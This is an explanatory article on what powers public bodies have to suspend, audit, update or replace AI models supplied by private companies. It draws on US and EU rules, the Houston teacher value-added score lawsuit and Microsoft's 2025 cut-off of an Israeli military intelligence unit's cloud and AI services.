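# Can a Government Oversee an AI Model It Cannot Run, Inspect or Replace?

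## What a government needs in order to control an AI system it uses

Public bodies in many countries use large language models, programs that take in text and produce text, to summarise files, answer questions from staff and write software. In most cases a private company (the supplier) trained the model, and that company or a cloud partner often runs it too. The public body using the model is the deployer. It controls the model through four powers: to suspend it (stop using it), to audit it (examine it), to update it (change it, or accept a new version) and to exit (move the work elsewhere). A deployer can have one power in full and lack another, because each depends on a different mix of files, machines, people and law.

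### Weights and the machines that run them

A model's weights, a very long list of numbers, determine how it behaves. During training, the supplier runs huge amounts of text through the model, and a program adjusts the weights until the output is good enough. After that, the weights stay fixed. Inference means running the finished model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes training as a large capital expense incurred once per model generation, and inference as an operating expense that recurs for as long as anyone uses the model.

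When a request arrives, the machine cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, turns them into numbers and combines those with the weights in a long series of multiplications. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The machine picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. This process does not change the weights, so the model learns nothing from a document it summarises unless somebody later trains it on that document.

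A model's weights are numbers stored in a file. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, more than any single AI chip can hold in memory, so an operator has to spread them over many chips. Smaller models need far less memory. An AI system also includes ordinary software around the weights: standing instructions that precede every request, filters that block some inputs or outputs, and a log. Anyone who can edit the instructions or filters can change what users get without touching the weights.

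### Who holds what

Under API-only access, the deployer sends the contents of each request to machines that the supplier or its cloud partner controls. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build a fully open AI search system, lists this as one of the problems of relying on an outside provider, since prompts and retrieved documents may contain confidential information.

On-premise deployment puts the model on machines that the government owns or controls. If the model is closed-weight, meaning the supplier does not publish its weights, the file may still be sealed, for example by encryption that lets the machine run the model without letting anyone read the file. Some governments instead use a secure enclave, a closed computing environment for sensitive work that the supplier cannot enter without permission. Sometimes a third-party contractor runs the enclave and holds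 the machines.

Anyone may download an open-weight model and run it within the terms of its licence. A government can run the model on its own computers or pay a cloud company to host it. If it uses a cloud company, it depends on that host much as it would under API-only access, except that another host can run the same model if the first one stops offering it.

| | API-only access | Closed weights on government machines | Open weights on government machines |
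|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | Supplier or cloud partner | On site, often sealed | On site, readable |
| Logs | Mostly with the supplier; the deployer has what its own software records | Usually the government | The government |
| New versions | Supplier decides what to offer and what to retire | Supplier makes them, government decides whether to install them | Anyone with the skill can make them, government decides |
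| Can the supplier stop the model? | Yes, at once | Only through a licence check or remote link, if there is one | No |

### The four powers in a benefits office

A benefits office might use a model to summarise claims. A claimant sends in forty pages of forms and medical letters, the model reduces them to one page, and a caseworker reads that page and decides the claim.

The office needs less to suspend the model than to control it in other ways. It can remove a button from its case software or block a network connection without having the model's weights or its own machines. It does need someone with the authority to order the suspension and someone who notices when it is needed. Noticing is harder, since a caseworker who reads only the summaries will not find out if they start to leave out disabilities.

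To audit the model, the office can take 500 old claims that experienced caseworkers have read in full, run them through the model and count the omissions. This needs only black-box access, which shows inputs and outputs and works over an API, but it takes staff who know both benefits law and testing. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum known as M-25-21, requires agencies that cannot access the code, model or data to test in other ways, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving their evaluation data to the vendor and obtaining results. The memo also encourages agencies to make sure that vendors do not train on test data, and an office that has given the vendor its 500 claims can no longer use them as a surprise test. White-box access, which also shows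 the weights and internal computations, requires a readable copy of the model, hardware to run it on and specialists whom few benefits offices employ.

The power to update means being able to change the system and to decide when changes arrive. Over an API, the office can rewrite its own instructions ("always list disabilities and dates"). It can also use version pinning, which keeps the service on one named version for as long as the supplier runs that version. If the office runs a closed model on its own machines, it can refuse a new version and keep the old one, but only the supplier can repair the weights. If the weights are open and the office has engineers and hardware, it can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on good summaries from the office's own files. After each change, the office needs to run its test claims again. Vought requires monitoring that can detect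 changes to a high-impact system after deployment, and new assessments after significant modifications.

Having a model's weights matters less for replacing it than one might expect. The office needs its data and instructions in a form that another system can read, a test set for comparing candidates, and either a contract with another supplier or the machines to run a substitute. Vought accordingly recommends contract terms that protect against vendor lock-in and a preference for products that work with those of other companies, but an agency can sign a contract without following these recommendations.

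### Switching off, doing without, and staying on

An office's ability to switch a model off is separate from its ability to do the work without it, and neither prevents the supplier from switching the model off. Suppose an office receives 900 claims a day, and a caseworker needs 20 minutes to review a full file but only 5 to review the model's summary. If each caseworker works seven and a half hours a day, the office needs 10 caseworkers with the model and 40 without it. If it has let 30 of them go, it still has the right to suspend the model, but doing so would leave it with too few caseworkers to keep up with the claims.

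A government can also force a supplier to withdraw a model that both the supplier and its customers want to keep running. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, from providing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national without a licence. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company saw no choice but to disable both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Customers who used the models through big cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty lay on the supplier. International access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July with tighter guardrails, which are technical features that make a model refuse or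 limit some requests.

With 10 caseworkers reading full files, the imaginary office would have built up a backlog of about 8,100 claims in the twelve working days between. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so an office that had already tested one of them could have switched to it over the weekend. A test set and reserve staff would not have kept Fable itself running. For that, a customer needs a working copy of the weights on machines outside the supplier's control. If the model itself is faulty and the office has to suspend it, such a copy doesn't help, and the office needs the 30 caseworkers or another model.

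### Possession, permission and skill

A government may hold a model's weights and still have no right to alter them. A supplier can forbid fine-tuning by contract, and open-weight licences sometimes set conditions on it. Contracts can also restrict sharing. OMB's memo M-25-21 orders agencies to share custom-developed models, including their weights, across the government, but exempts any agency that a contractual obligation prevents from sharing. OMB evidently expected some agencies to hold weights that they may not pass to other agencies.

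Permission is also of little use without skilled people. Woodward and Rogoyski give their own order-of-magnitude estimates of the costs for a state without a leading AI company of its own. Domestic machines to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning a model for a national language would cost single-digit millions, and employing people to test, adapt and operate these systems would cost tens of millions a year. They are more confident that nothing else on the list works without those people.

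Running one AI service costs much less than a national programme. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports on an experiment in which AI-based public services ran on premises within modest computing and financial limits. This supports the idea that a benefits office could run its own summariser, but leaves open whether the office could judge or repair one. *Project Greenhouse* argues that building on somebody else's open-weight model may not give an organisation the control it wants, and proposes a fully open model that the organisation can govern from end to end.

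A downloaded model keeps working but becomes outdated, and its maker may withhold the next generation. Governments may also restrict which foreign models their own firms and allies use. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them, and not to count on a download site staying open.

### Why public bodies need these powers, and what the law requires

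A claimant who distrusts the benefits office's summaries cannot take the claim to a competing office. The office decides under law and must be able to explain and correct its decisions, whoever made the software. It must also keep paying people if the supplier retires a model, goes out of business or receives an order from its home government. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a decision framework for governments, also raises the political concern that a state relying on a third party's model may give up some control over how its citizens hear about history or national identity.

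The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes part of this a legal duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system based on its instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the supplier (the Act's "provider") or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control".

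Deployers must keep only the logs they control. An office with API-only access may control few of them, so the Act requires the least record-keeping from the deployers who depend most on their supplier. The monitoring duty also depends on the supplier, which writes the instructions. The duty to suspend applies in full under every arrangement, but Article 26 does not require deployers to keep a fallback.

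None of this binds deployers yet. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include judging eligibility for public benefits, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already in service by then are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A tool that only summarises may not count as high-risk, because the Act exempts some systems that merely prepare a human assessment. Choosing an open-weight model does not avoid the high-risk rules, because the amended Act exempts open-source systems only if nobody puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital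 Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Vought already requires US federal agencies to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use does not comply with a set of minimum practices. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety, and Vought presumes that this is true of AI used for decisions on benefits. The minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuous monitoring, human oversight and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow them.

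Small, short pilots are exempt from this duty if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer may also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that can no longer do its work without the model would probably meet the second condition, so its dependence could be a reason to keep a non-compliant system running. Waivers require yearly certification and a report to OMB within 30 days.

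The memo was still the reference point in October 2026, when *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) described a new Department of Homeland Security directive with language aligned with the memo. The directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its list of prohibited uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule".

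M-25-22, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents alongside M-25-21, guides how agencies buy AI. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025) requires certain terms in contracts for language models. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. The president issued a separate memo for national security agencies in June 2026. It calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

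### Three answers in the debate

*What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, a legal article on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, comes closest to supporting the view that good contracts are enough. In its account, a company's power to restrict government use depends on the acquisition pathway, the contract type and the negotiated terms. An agency can settle much of this before it signs. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic dispute proves sovereign AI is next economic battleground* also calls for control and access to be defined before signing, but it wants agencies to hold the operational keys as well.

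Grogan argues that "a government that holds the weights commands the capability on its own terms", because no supplier can take the model back by changing its API policy. This is a strong argument that holding the weights protects a government from losing access to the model. It is much weaker on audit and repair, because these require staff as well as the weights.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wants a choice of suppliers. He said the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs" for government-owned environments, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*. *Buy versus Build an LLM* also treats reliance on too few suppliers as a threat to sovereignty, whoever owns the model. But a second American supplier would not have protected a ministry outside the United States in June 2026 if the Commerce Department had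 sent both companies the same letter.

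## Houston's schools and the teacher scores nobody could check

Years before public bodies began to use language models, the Houston Independent School District (HISD) in Texas was pushing out teachers partly because of scores it could not check. The scores came from the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), a statistical model that estimates how much each teacher adds to pupils' test results. HISD licensed EVAAS from the SAS Institute, a software company in North Carolina. The model is far simpler than a language model, but the arrangement resembled API-only access because SAS kept the software, did the calculations and delivered the results.

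HISD began using the scores in appraisals in 2011-12. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), pupils' performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014 and 30% in 2014-15. In 2012 the district made low value-added growth a ground for not renewing a contract and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, but only 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of the three school years to 2014. HISD maintained that it dismissed nobody on the scores alone, but it sent four teachers termination letters that cited only poor student progress or low value-added growth.

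### From test results to a rating

SAS describes the calculation in a white paper, *SAS EVAAS for K-12: Statistical Models*. For subjects with a test every year, such as reading and mathematics, the software first ranks each pupil's test score among those of all pupils in the state. In the paper's example, 43.5% of pupils score below 425 and another 3.4% score exactly 425. Counting half of that second group as lower gives a percentile rank of 45.2. The software then converts the rank to a scale with an average of 50, on which 425 becomes 47.45. A pupil who gets 47.45 again the next year has kept her place in the state, so her gain is zero. In the model, a gain of zero is a normal year's growth.

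The obvious way to score a teacher is by the average gain of the class, but missing test scores can distort that average. SAS gives an example of ten pupils with an average gain of 5.8 points. If four of them are each missing one of the two scores, the average gain of the other six is 3.97. Subtracting the average of all the available earlier scores from the average of all the available later ones gives 9.57. EVAAS uses the correlation between earlier and later scores to estimate what both averages would be with no scores missing, which in this example gives a gain of about 5.8.

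The model also has to divide the credit among teachers, since a fifth-grader's result owes something to the teachers of earlier years. It treats each test score as a sum:

score = average for that subject, grade and year + effect of this year's teacher + effects of earlier teachers + unexplained remainder

If two teachers shared a class, the model weights each teacher's effect by their share of the teaching. Nobody can observe these effects directly, so the software estimates all of them together. It treats every teacher as average until there is evidence otherwise, and the fewer pupils a teacher has, the more it adjusts the estimate towards the average.

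A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose two classes fall 6 points short of the expected growth, pupils' gains typically vary by 15 points around their class average, and true teacher effects vary by 5 points. The standard formula multiplies the shortfall by n / (n + 15²/5²), where n is the number of pupils. A teacher with 9 pupils scores 3 points below average, and a teacher with 27 pupils scores 4.5 points below.

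The last step divides the estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to produce an index. HISD sorted the index into five ratings. A score of 2 or more meant "well above", from -1 up to 1 meant "no detectable difference", and under -2 meant "well below". In the invented example, the teacher with 9 pupils has a standard error of about 3.5, an index of about -0.85 and the middle rating. The teacher with 27 pupils has a standard error of about 2.5, an index of -1.8 and the rating "below", although the two classes did equally badly.

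A teacher's score therefore depends on children she has never taught. Her pupils are ranked against pupils across the state, and the results of her colleagues' other pupils affect how much credit those colleagues get for the pupils they share with her. Suppose the records put a struggling boy in Ms Lee's class when he was in Mr Cruz's. Correcting the mistake raises Lee's estimate and lowers Cruz's. It also changes how much the model attributes to the boy's later teachers, which very slightly changes the estimates for every teacher who shares pupils with them.

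HISD similarly told teachers that it could not recalculate a single score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the entire district, HISD would have to pay again, and every other teacher's report might change. Stephen Smith, the magistrate judge who heard the case, called this "house-of-cards fragility". The phrase probably overstates the danger to other teachers, since a change to one pupil's data among more than 200,000 would hardly move most scores. But the ratings had sharp boundaries, so a small change could move a teacher from "below" (an index of -1.99) to "well below" (-2.01). A teacher whose own records were wrong could not get a prompt correction.

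### What the district and the teachers' expert could check

The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, and nine teachers sued the Houston Independent School District (HISD) in 2014. The judge, Stephen Smith, distinguished a score's validity, meaning whether it measured good teaching, from its accuracy. A score was accurate if SAS, the company that calculated it, had followed its own method, used the right data and run properly tested software.

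HISD could not establish that the scores were accurate, because SAS treated its source code and much of its method as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. HISD also admitted that it did not check the scores itself or pay anyone else to. Secrecy explains only part of this, since the district had class lists and its own pupils' test results and could have hired a statistician to look for suspicious patterns. *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System*, a study of this kind by outside researchers, analysed the EVAAS results of more than 1,700 Houston teachers and found them broadly as valid and reliable as those of other value-added models, though possibly more biased. Such a study, now called a black-box audit, can find a bias against teachers of a certain type, but it cannot show whether SAS calculated Ms Lee's own score correctly,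 which she needs to know if the district wants to dismiss her for it.

One of the teachers' experts, Jesse Rothstein, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, got a closer look. The National Education Policy Center's *Houston Lawsuit Update, with Summary of Expert Witnesses' Findings about the EVAAS*, by the teachers' other expert, Audrey Amrein-Beardsley, reports that after months of negotiation over a protective order, SAS let Rothstein view the program code on a laptop in its lawyer's office in San Francisco. He still could not reproduce the scores, and said that HISD's information about the model was "far from sufficient". According to Amrein-Beardsley's account in Ravitch (2017), *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, SAS later accused the plaintiffs of violating the order, and the court overruled the company.

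Rothstein learned more from the district's data than from the code. He built another value-added model, ran it on Houston's data and got quite different rankings. He also found that teachers' EVAAS scores swung widely from year to year, that EVAAS overstated the scores' precision, and that teachers with few pupils overwhelmingly received the middle rating. Battelle for Kids' *EVAAS Myth Busters* defended the system's precision. It put the standard errors in Houston at 1 to 4 points, compared with teacher gains that ranged from about -15 to 15, and argued that allowing for the error kept the district from misclassifying teachers as well above or well below average. Neither side's figures could show whether SAS had made a mistake in a particular teacher's score.

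### One claim went forward and three failed

In May 2017 Smith let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take a person's property without a fair procedure, and a teacher's right to keep a job under contract counts as property. Earlier decisions by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, required a school district to give its reasons in enough detail for the teacher to show any error in them. Smith found that Houston's teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores.

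Smith relied on a 1982 decision, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*. Two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. When they wanted the samples retested, the samples no longer existed. The controllers could question the laboratory's director and learn how the tests worked in general, but the appeals court held that this was not enough because they could not check their own results. HISD replied that a score was only one factor and that a hearing officer was free to ignore it. Smith thought no officer would freely disregard the number the district used to define ineffective teachers.

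The other claims failed. The teachers argued that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of employing effective teachers. Smith answered that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", and Rothstein himself had agreed that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results. Smith also rejected the argument that the system was too vague, since teachers knew that a low score could cost them their jobs. The teachers also claimed that the district violated equal protection through an alleged policy of making supervisors adjust their classroom ratings to match the EVAAS scores. Smith found that this did not classify teachers, and that the system would pass the rationality test anyway. Under the ruling, a public body could use a crude measure but could not dismiss people over a result they had no means of checking.

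The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. HISD agreed not to use value-added scores to terminate a teacher while the teacher cannot independently test or challenge the score, according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. It also agreed to set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to advise on appraisals and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The terms did not affect SAS's trade secrets or forbid using value-added scores for other purposes. Zeph Capo, the union's president, expected the settlement to end such dismissals in practice because HISD had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

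By then the district had left SAS. In June 2016 the school board split 3-3 on renewing the $680,000-a-year contract, as Ravitch (2016) reported in *Audrey Amrein-Beardsley Why Houston Kicked Out EVAAS, Its Teacher Evaluation Vendor*, and the contract lapsed. The district had some reason to stay, since it had received or expected more than $4 million in federal grants that required value-added estimates. Loewus (2017) noted in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that it had not replaced the vendor. The district could easily suspend the scores and leave SAS because principals could still appraise teachers by watching them teach, but it had no power to audit the scores.

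### Trade secrets and what the code would have added

The district argued for secrecy in its brief, warning that forced disclosure could "put SAS out of business". A competitor with the code could sell the same calculation without having paid to develop it, and Smith called the secrecy of commercial algorithms understandable. But he did not accept that trade secrets allow a public body to violate its employees' rights. If the two conflict, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". Under that remedy, SAS could keep its code, but the district would have to stop using the scores in that way.

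Defenders of EVAAS have also argued that it was never very secret. *'Value Added' Pioneer Says Stinging Critique of Method Is Off-Base* (Viadero, 2008) reported that William Sanders, the statistician behind the method, had described the model in a 1997 paper. Researchers at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere wrote their own software from that description, though Sanders never shared his algorithms. The Pennsylvania Department of Education's *Methodology, Research & Statewide Data* also describes the method as published and peer reviewed. Publication lets outsiders examine the method, as Vosters, Guarino and Wooldridge (2018) did when they tested one of the two EVAAS models on simulated teachers whose true effects they knew. But it does not help a teacher who suspects a mistake in her own records, just as a general account of urine testing did not help the controllers. Publication also somewhat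 weakens the commercial argument for secrecy. If rivals can already imitate the method from published papers, SAS risks less by letting an expert sworn to secrecy run the code.

Rothstein's visit to San Francisco suggests that source code alone would not have been enough to recalculate a score. He would have needed software he could run, the rules for handling awkward cases such as missing tests, and several years of results for every pupil in the comparison. Smith noted that even the test scores of a teacher's own pupils would be of little use without the others. The data alone would not have been enough either, because Rothstein's own model gave different rankings when applied to the same district's data. By contrast, a second laboratory testing the same urine sample should get the same answer.

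Reading the code can be more useful in other systems. In Arkansas, a program that allocated home care to Medicaid patients failed to account properly for cerebral palsy and diabetes. According to the AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), the errors were discovered only during a lawsuit, after close examination of the code and its documentation. An expert can spot a missing diagnosis in the rules, but the code would not show that a pupil was on the wrong class list.

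Few teachers could rerun their scores themselves, and a school district has good reason not to give one teacher the test records of thousands of students. It would be more practical for the district's contract to let an independent statistician rerun disputed scores in confidence and to require SAS to correct mistakes at a fixed price. HISD was in a much better position to ask for these terms before it signed the contract than a teacher was after she received a termination letter.

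### Rights to inspect since Houston

The Houston decision does not bind other courts, and because of the settlement no appeals court reviewed it. The law elsewhere was less favourable to people who could not examine their scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court had allowed judges to consider a proprietary risk score in sentencing so long as it did not determine the outcome. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes a prisoner whose parole board turned him down, citing a "high risk" score from COMPAS, a commercial program. Neither he nor the board knew how COMPAS had calculated it.

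Some firmer rights have followed, mostly in criminal cases. A 2019 Idaho law lets defendants review the calculations behind their own pretrial risk scores and bars the scoring tools' makers from using trade secrecy to block disclosure in court. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence the source code of a commercial DNA program under a protective order. These rights belong to defendants, so a school district or benefits office that wants to inspect its supplier's system still depends largely on its contract. The testing rules in OMB's memo M-25-21 bind only federal agencies.

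A settlement can also create a duty to test. Idaho had cut some disabled people's benefits using a formula it called a trade secret. A class action that began in 2012 was settled four years later, and the state agreed to make the formula less arbitrary and test it regularly, according to MuckRock's *In case after case, courts reshape the rules around AI*.

In Texas, SAS now works with the state education agency and Texas Tech University to produce value-added reports for a statewide teacher-pay programme. SAS's *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024) sets out the model and data rules for that programme, so an outside statistician has more information than a Houston teacher had in 2012. Houston's appraisals again include growth in test scores, and Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay-for-performance plan* reported that the appraisals would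 help set many salaries from 2026-27. The 2017 settlement covers only terminations. A teacher who wanted to challenge an unverifiable score that affected her pay would first have to show she had a protected right to the money, and in 2016 a federal court in Tennessee held that teachers there had no such right to their bonuses.

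## Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli military unit in 2025

In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, after journalists reported that military intelligence was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's machines. The ministry could not prevent the cut-off because it controlled neither the machines nor the AI services running on them. But it had seven weeks' warning, which was apparently enough time to move the recordings elsewhere.

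### From the investigation to the cut-off

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit comparable to the US National Security Agency. The investigation drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud platform. The unit's own servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but with Azure it began to store the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank.

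By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit's recordings had helped plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

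Microsoft said it had not known that anyone was using its services to spy on civilians, and the army denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. In May, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken the company's terms. On 15 August, the company opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

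On 25 September, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that the company had decided to "cease and disable" specified subscriptions. He did not name Unit 8200 or the AI services involved. The rest of the military kept its access, and Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

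### How a host suspends a customer

A cloud customer's storage, computing and AI services are grouped into accounts called subscriptions for billing and administration. A large ministry may have dozens. When one of its programs sends a sentence to a hosted model for translation, it includes a digital key. The host's software checks that the key is valid and the subscription is active before passing the text to the model. Once an administrator at the host has disabled the subscription, the check fails and the program gets an error message.

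The host can cut off a customer without altering the model or having trained it, and the model goes on serving other customers. It can also cut off one unit and keep serving the rest of a ministry, as Microsoft did. This power comes entirely from running the machines, but Microsoft's permission to use it came from the contract. The company described its dealings with the ministry as "a standard commercial relationship", under the same terms of service as for any other customer, and those terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

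Encryption would not have helped the ministry much. A customer that keeps the keys to its stored files can stop the host from reading them, but the host can still withhold the files. Even secrecy is harder to keep with an AI service, because the model normally needs readable text or audio.

After a cut-off, a customer keeps whatever it has copied elsewhere, such as its recordings, finished transcripts, software and instructions. Microsoft's standard terms also give customers 90 days after a subscription ends to retrieve their data. But the customer can no longer use the model. If it fine-tuned a closed-weight model through the service, it still has the training examples but usually not the tuned weights, so it has to repeat the training on another model.

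Suppliers find it harder to police software that runs on a customer's own servers. Microsoft acknowledged in May that it cannot see how customers use such software, and Anthropic has said it had no way to switch off Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### What Microsoft could learn without reading the files

Smith said Microsoft never opened the ministry's content during the review. The investigators examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

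A host has to measure what each customer uses in order to bill for it, so it knows from such records how many terabytes a subscription stores, in which country, and how many hours of speech it transcribes. Suppose a bill lists 50,000 hours of Arabic speech a day. The customer could be an intelligence agency recording a population, or a telephone company transcribing its customer-service calls. The host cannot tell from the bill alone whose voices they are or whether the speakers agreed to be recorded.

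Contact with the customer can fill some of that gap. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact with the unit. One intelligence source said that the company's Israeli managers heard about audio files that no longer fitted on the military's servers, and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out."

Yet Microsoft's first review missed the misuse, despite interviews with dozens of employees. The second review found supporting evidence in under six weeks, using much the same kinds of records. The main difference was probably that the investigators now had an allegation naming a unit, a type of data and a means of storage. Smith thanked the Guardian and conceded that some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. A July 2026 shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice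 group in Seattle, complains that journalists found the misuse and Microsoft's own human rights checks did not. The complaint is fair, but the obvious remedy is for Microsoft to read customers' files to enforce its terms, and few ministries would trust a host that did so.

Secrecy rules may also have kept information from headquarters. An employee with an Israeli security clearance can know what a project is for and be forbidden to tell a manager in the United States. Microsoft did not say that this had happened, but in its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, it promised to look more closely at how it manages clearances in certain countries. The report also describes a new channel for employees to raise concerns about the use of Microsoft's technology, anonymously if they wish.

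In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left after four years. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributed his departure to the findings of a team from abroad that had examined the branch's defence ties. Microsoft declined to comment on the reported investigation, according to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties*. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) reported that in August the company gave the job to Amsterdam, who had run Nvidia's Israeli business for a decade.

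### Where the recordings went, and the AI work

The recordings left the Netherlands well before the cut-off. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reported that the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes and that the unit moved it hastily after the August investigation came out. The Guardian's sources dated the transfer to early August, within days of publication. A transfer that fast is feasible, because a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second can move 8,000 terabytes in about seven and a half days.

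*IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* cites military officials who said the unit had backed everything up and lost no information. The Guardian's sources expected the data to go to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Neither Amazon nor the army would comment. Microsoft's final report says only that the ministry "apparently planned" to move the data to a competitor.

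Far less is known about the AI services. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* reports the investigation's finding that the military used Azure to compile intercepted calls and messages, which it transcribed, translated and checked against its own targeting systems. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) predicted that changing providers would take time and might make intelligence analysis less efficient for a while, but would not paralyse the unit. Officials insisted that the army's operational capabilities were undamaged, but they spoke anonymously and had good reason to say so whether or not it was true. Neither Microsoft nor the army has said which models the unit lost, what replaced them, or whether the replacements handle Palestinian Arabic equally well.

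Unit 8200 could not have replaced the models by copying the recordings to another cloud, but it was better placed than most public bodies to switch to new ones. The Guardian and +972 Magazine had reported in March 2025 that it was building its own language model, trained on intercepted conversations. Microsoft said in the final report, published in June 2026, that it still supplied the wider ministry with AI services, including translation.

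### The International Criminal Court's email

A few months earlier, the International Criminal Court in The Hague had also discovered how much it depended on Microsoft. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

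Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. It also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. These statements can both be true, since an organisation may keep its service while one person loses an account, but they leave unclear whether Microsoft or the court's administrators disabled the account, and who insisted on it. Microsoft later told the New York Times that the decision had been made in consultation with the court. It also said that it had not suspended the email accounts of four judges whom the United States sanctioned in June, and that it had since changed its policies to protect customers in such situations.

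This case concerned office software rather than an AI model, but it is a useful comparison because the pressure came from American sanctions rather than Microsoft's terms of service. A customer that follows its supplier's terms still cannot stop the supplier's home government from imposing sanctions. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 exposed foreign governments to the same kind of risk.

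In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from the German state-owned company ZenDiS. Moving staff to new office software is tedious but leaves the words in a letter unchanged, whereas a different AI model may summarise the same letter differently.

Israel's defence ministry lost some services but kept Office and Windows. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the ministry had kept them despite pressure from finance ministry officials to move to Google's office software.

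### A check on abuse or a private veto

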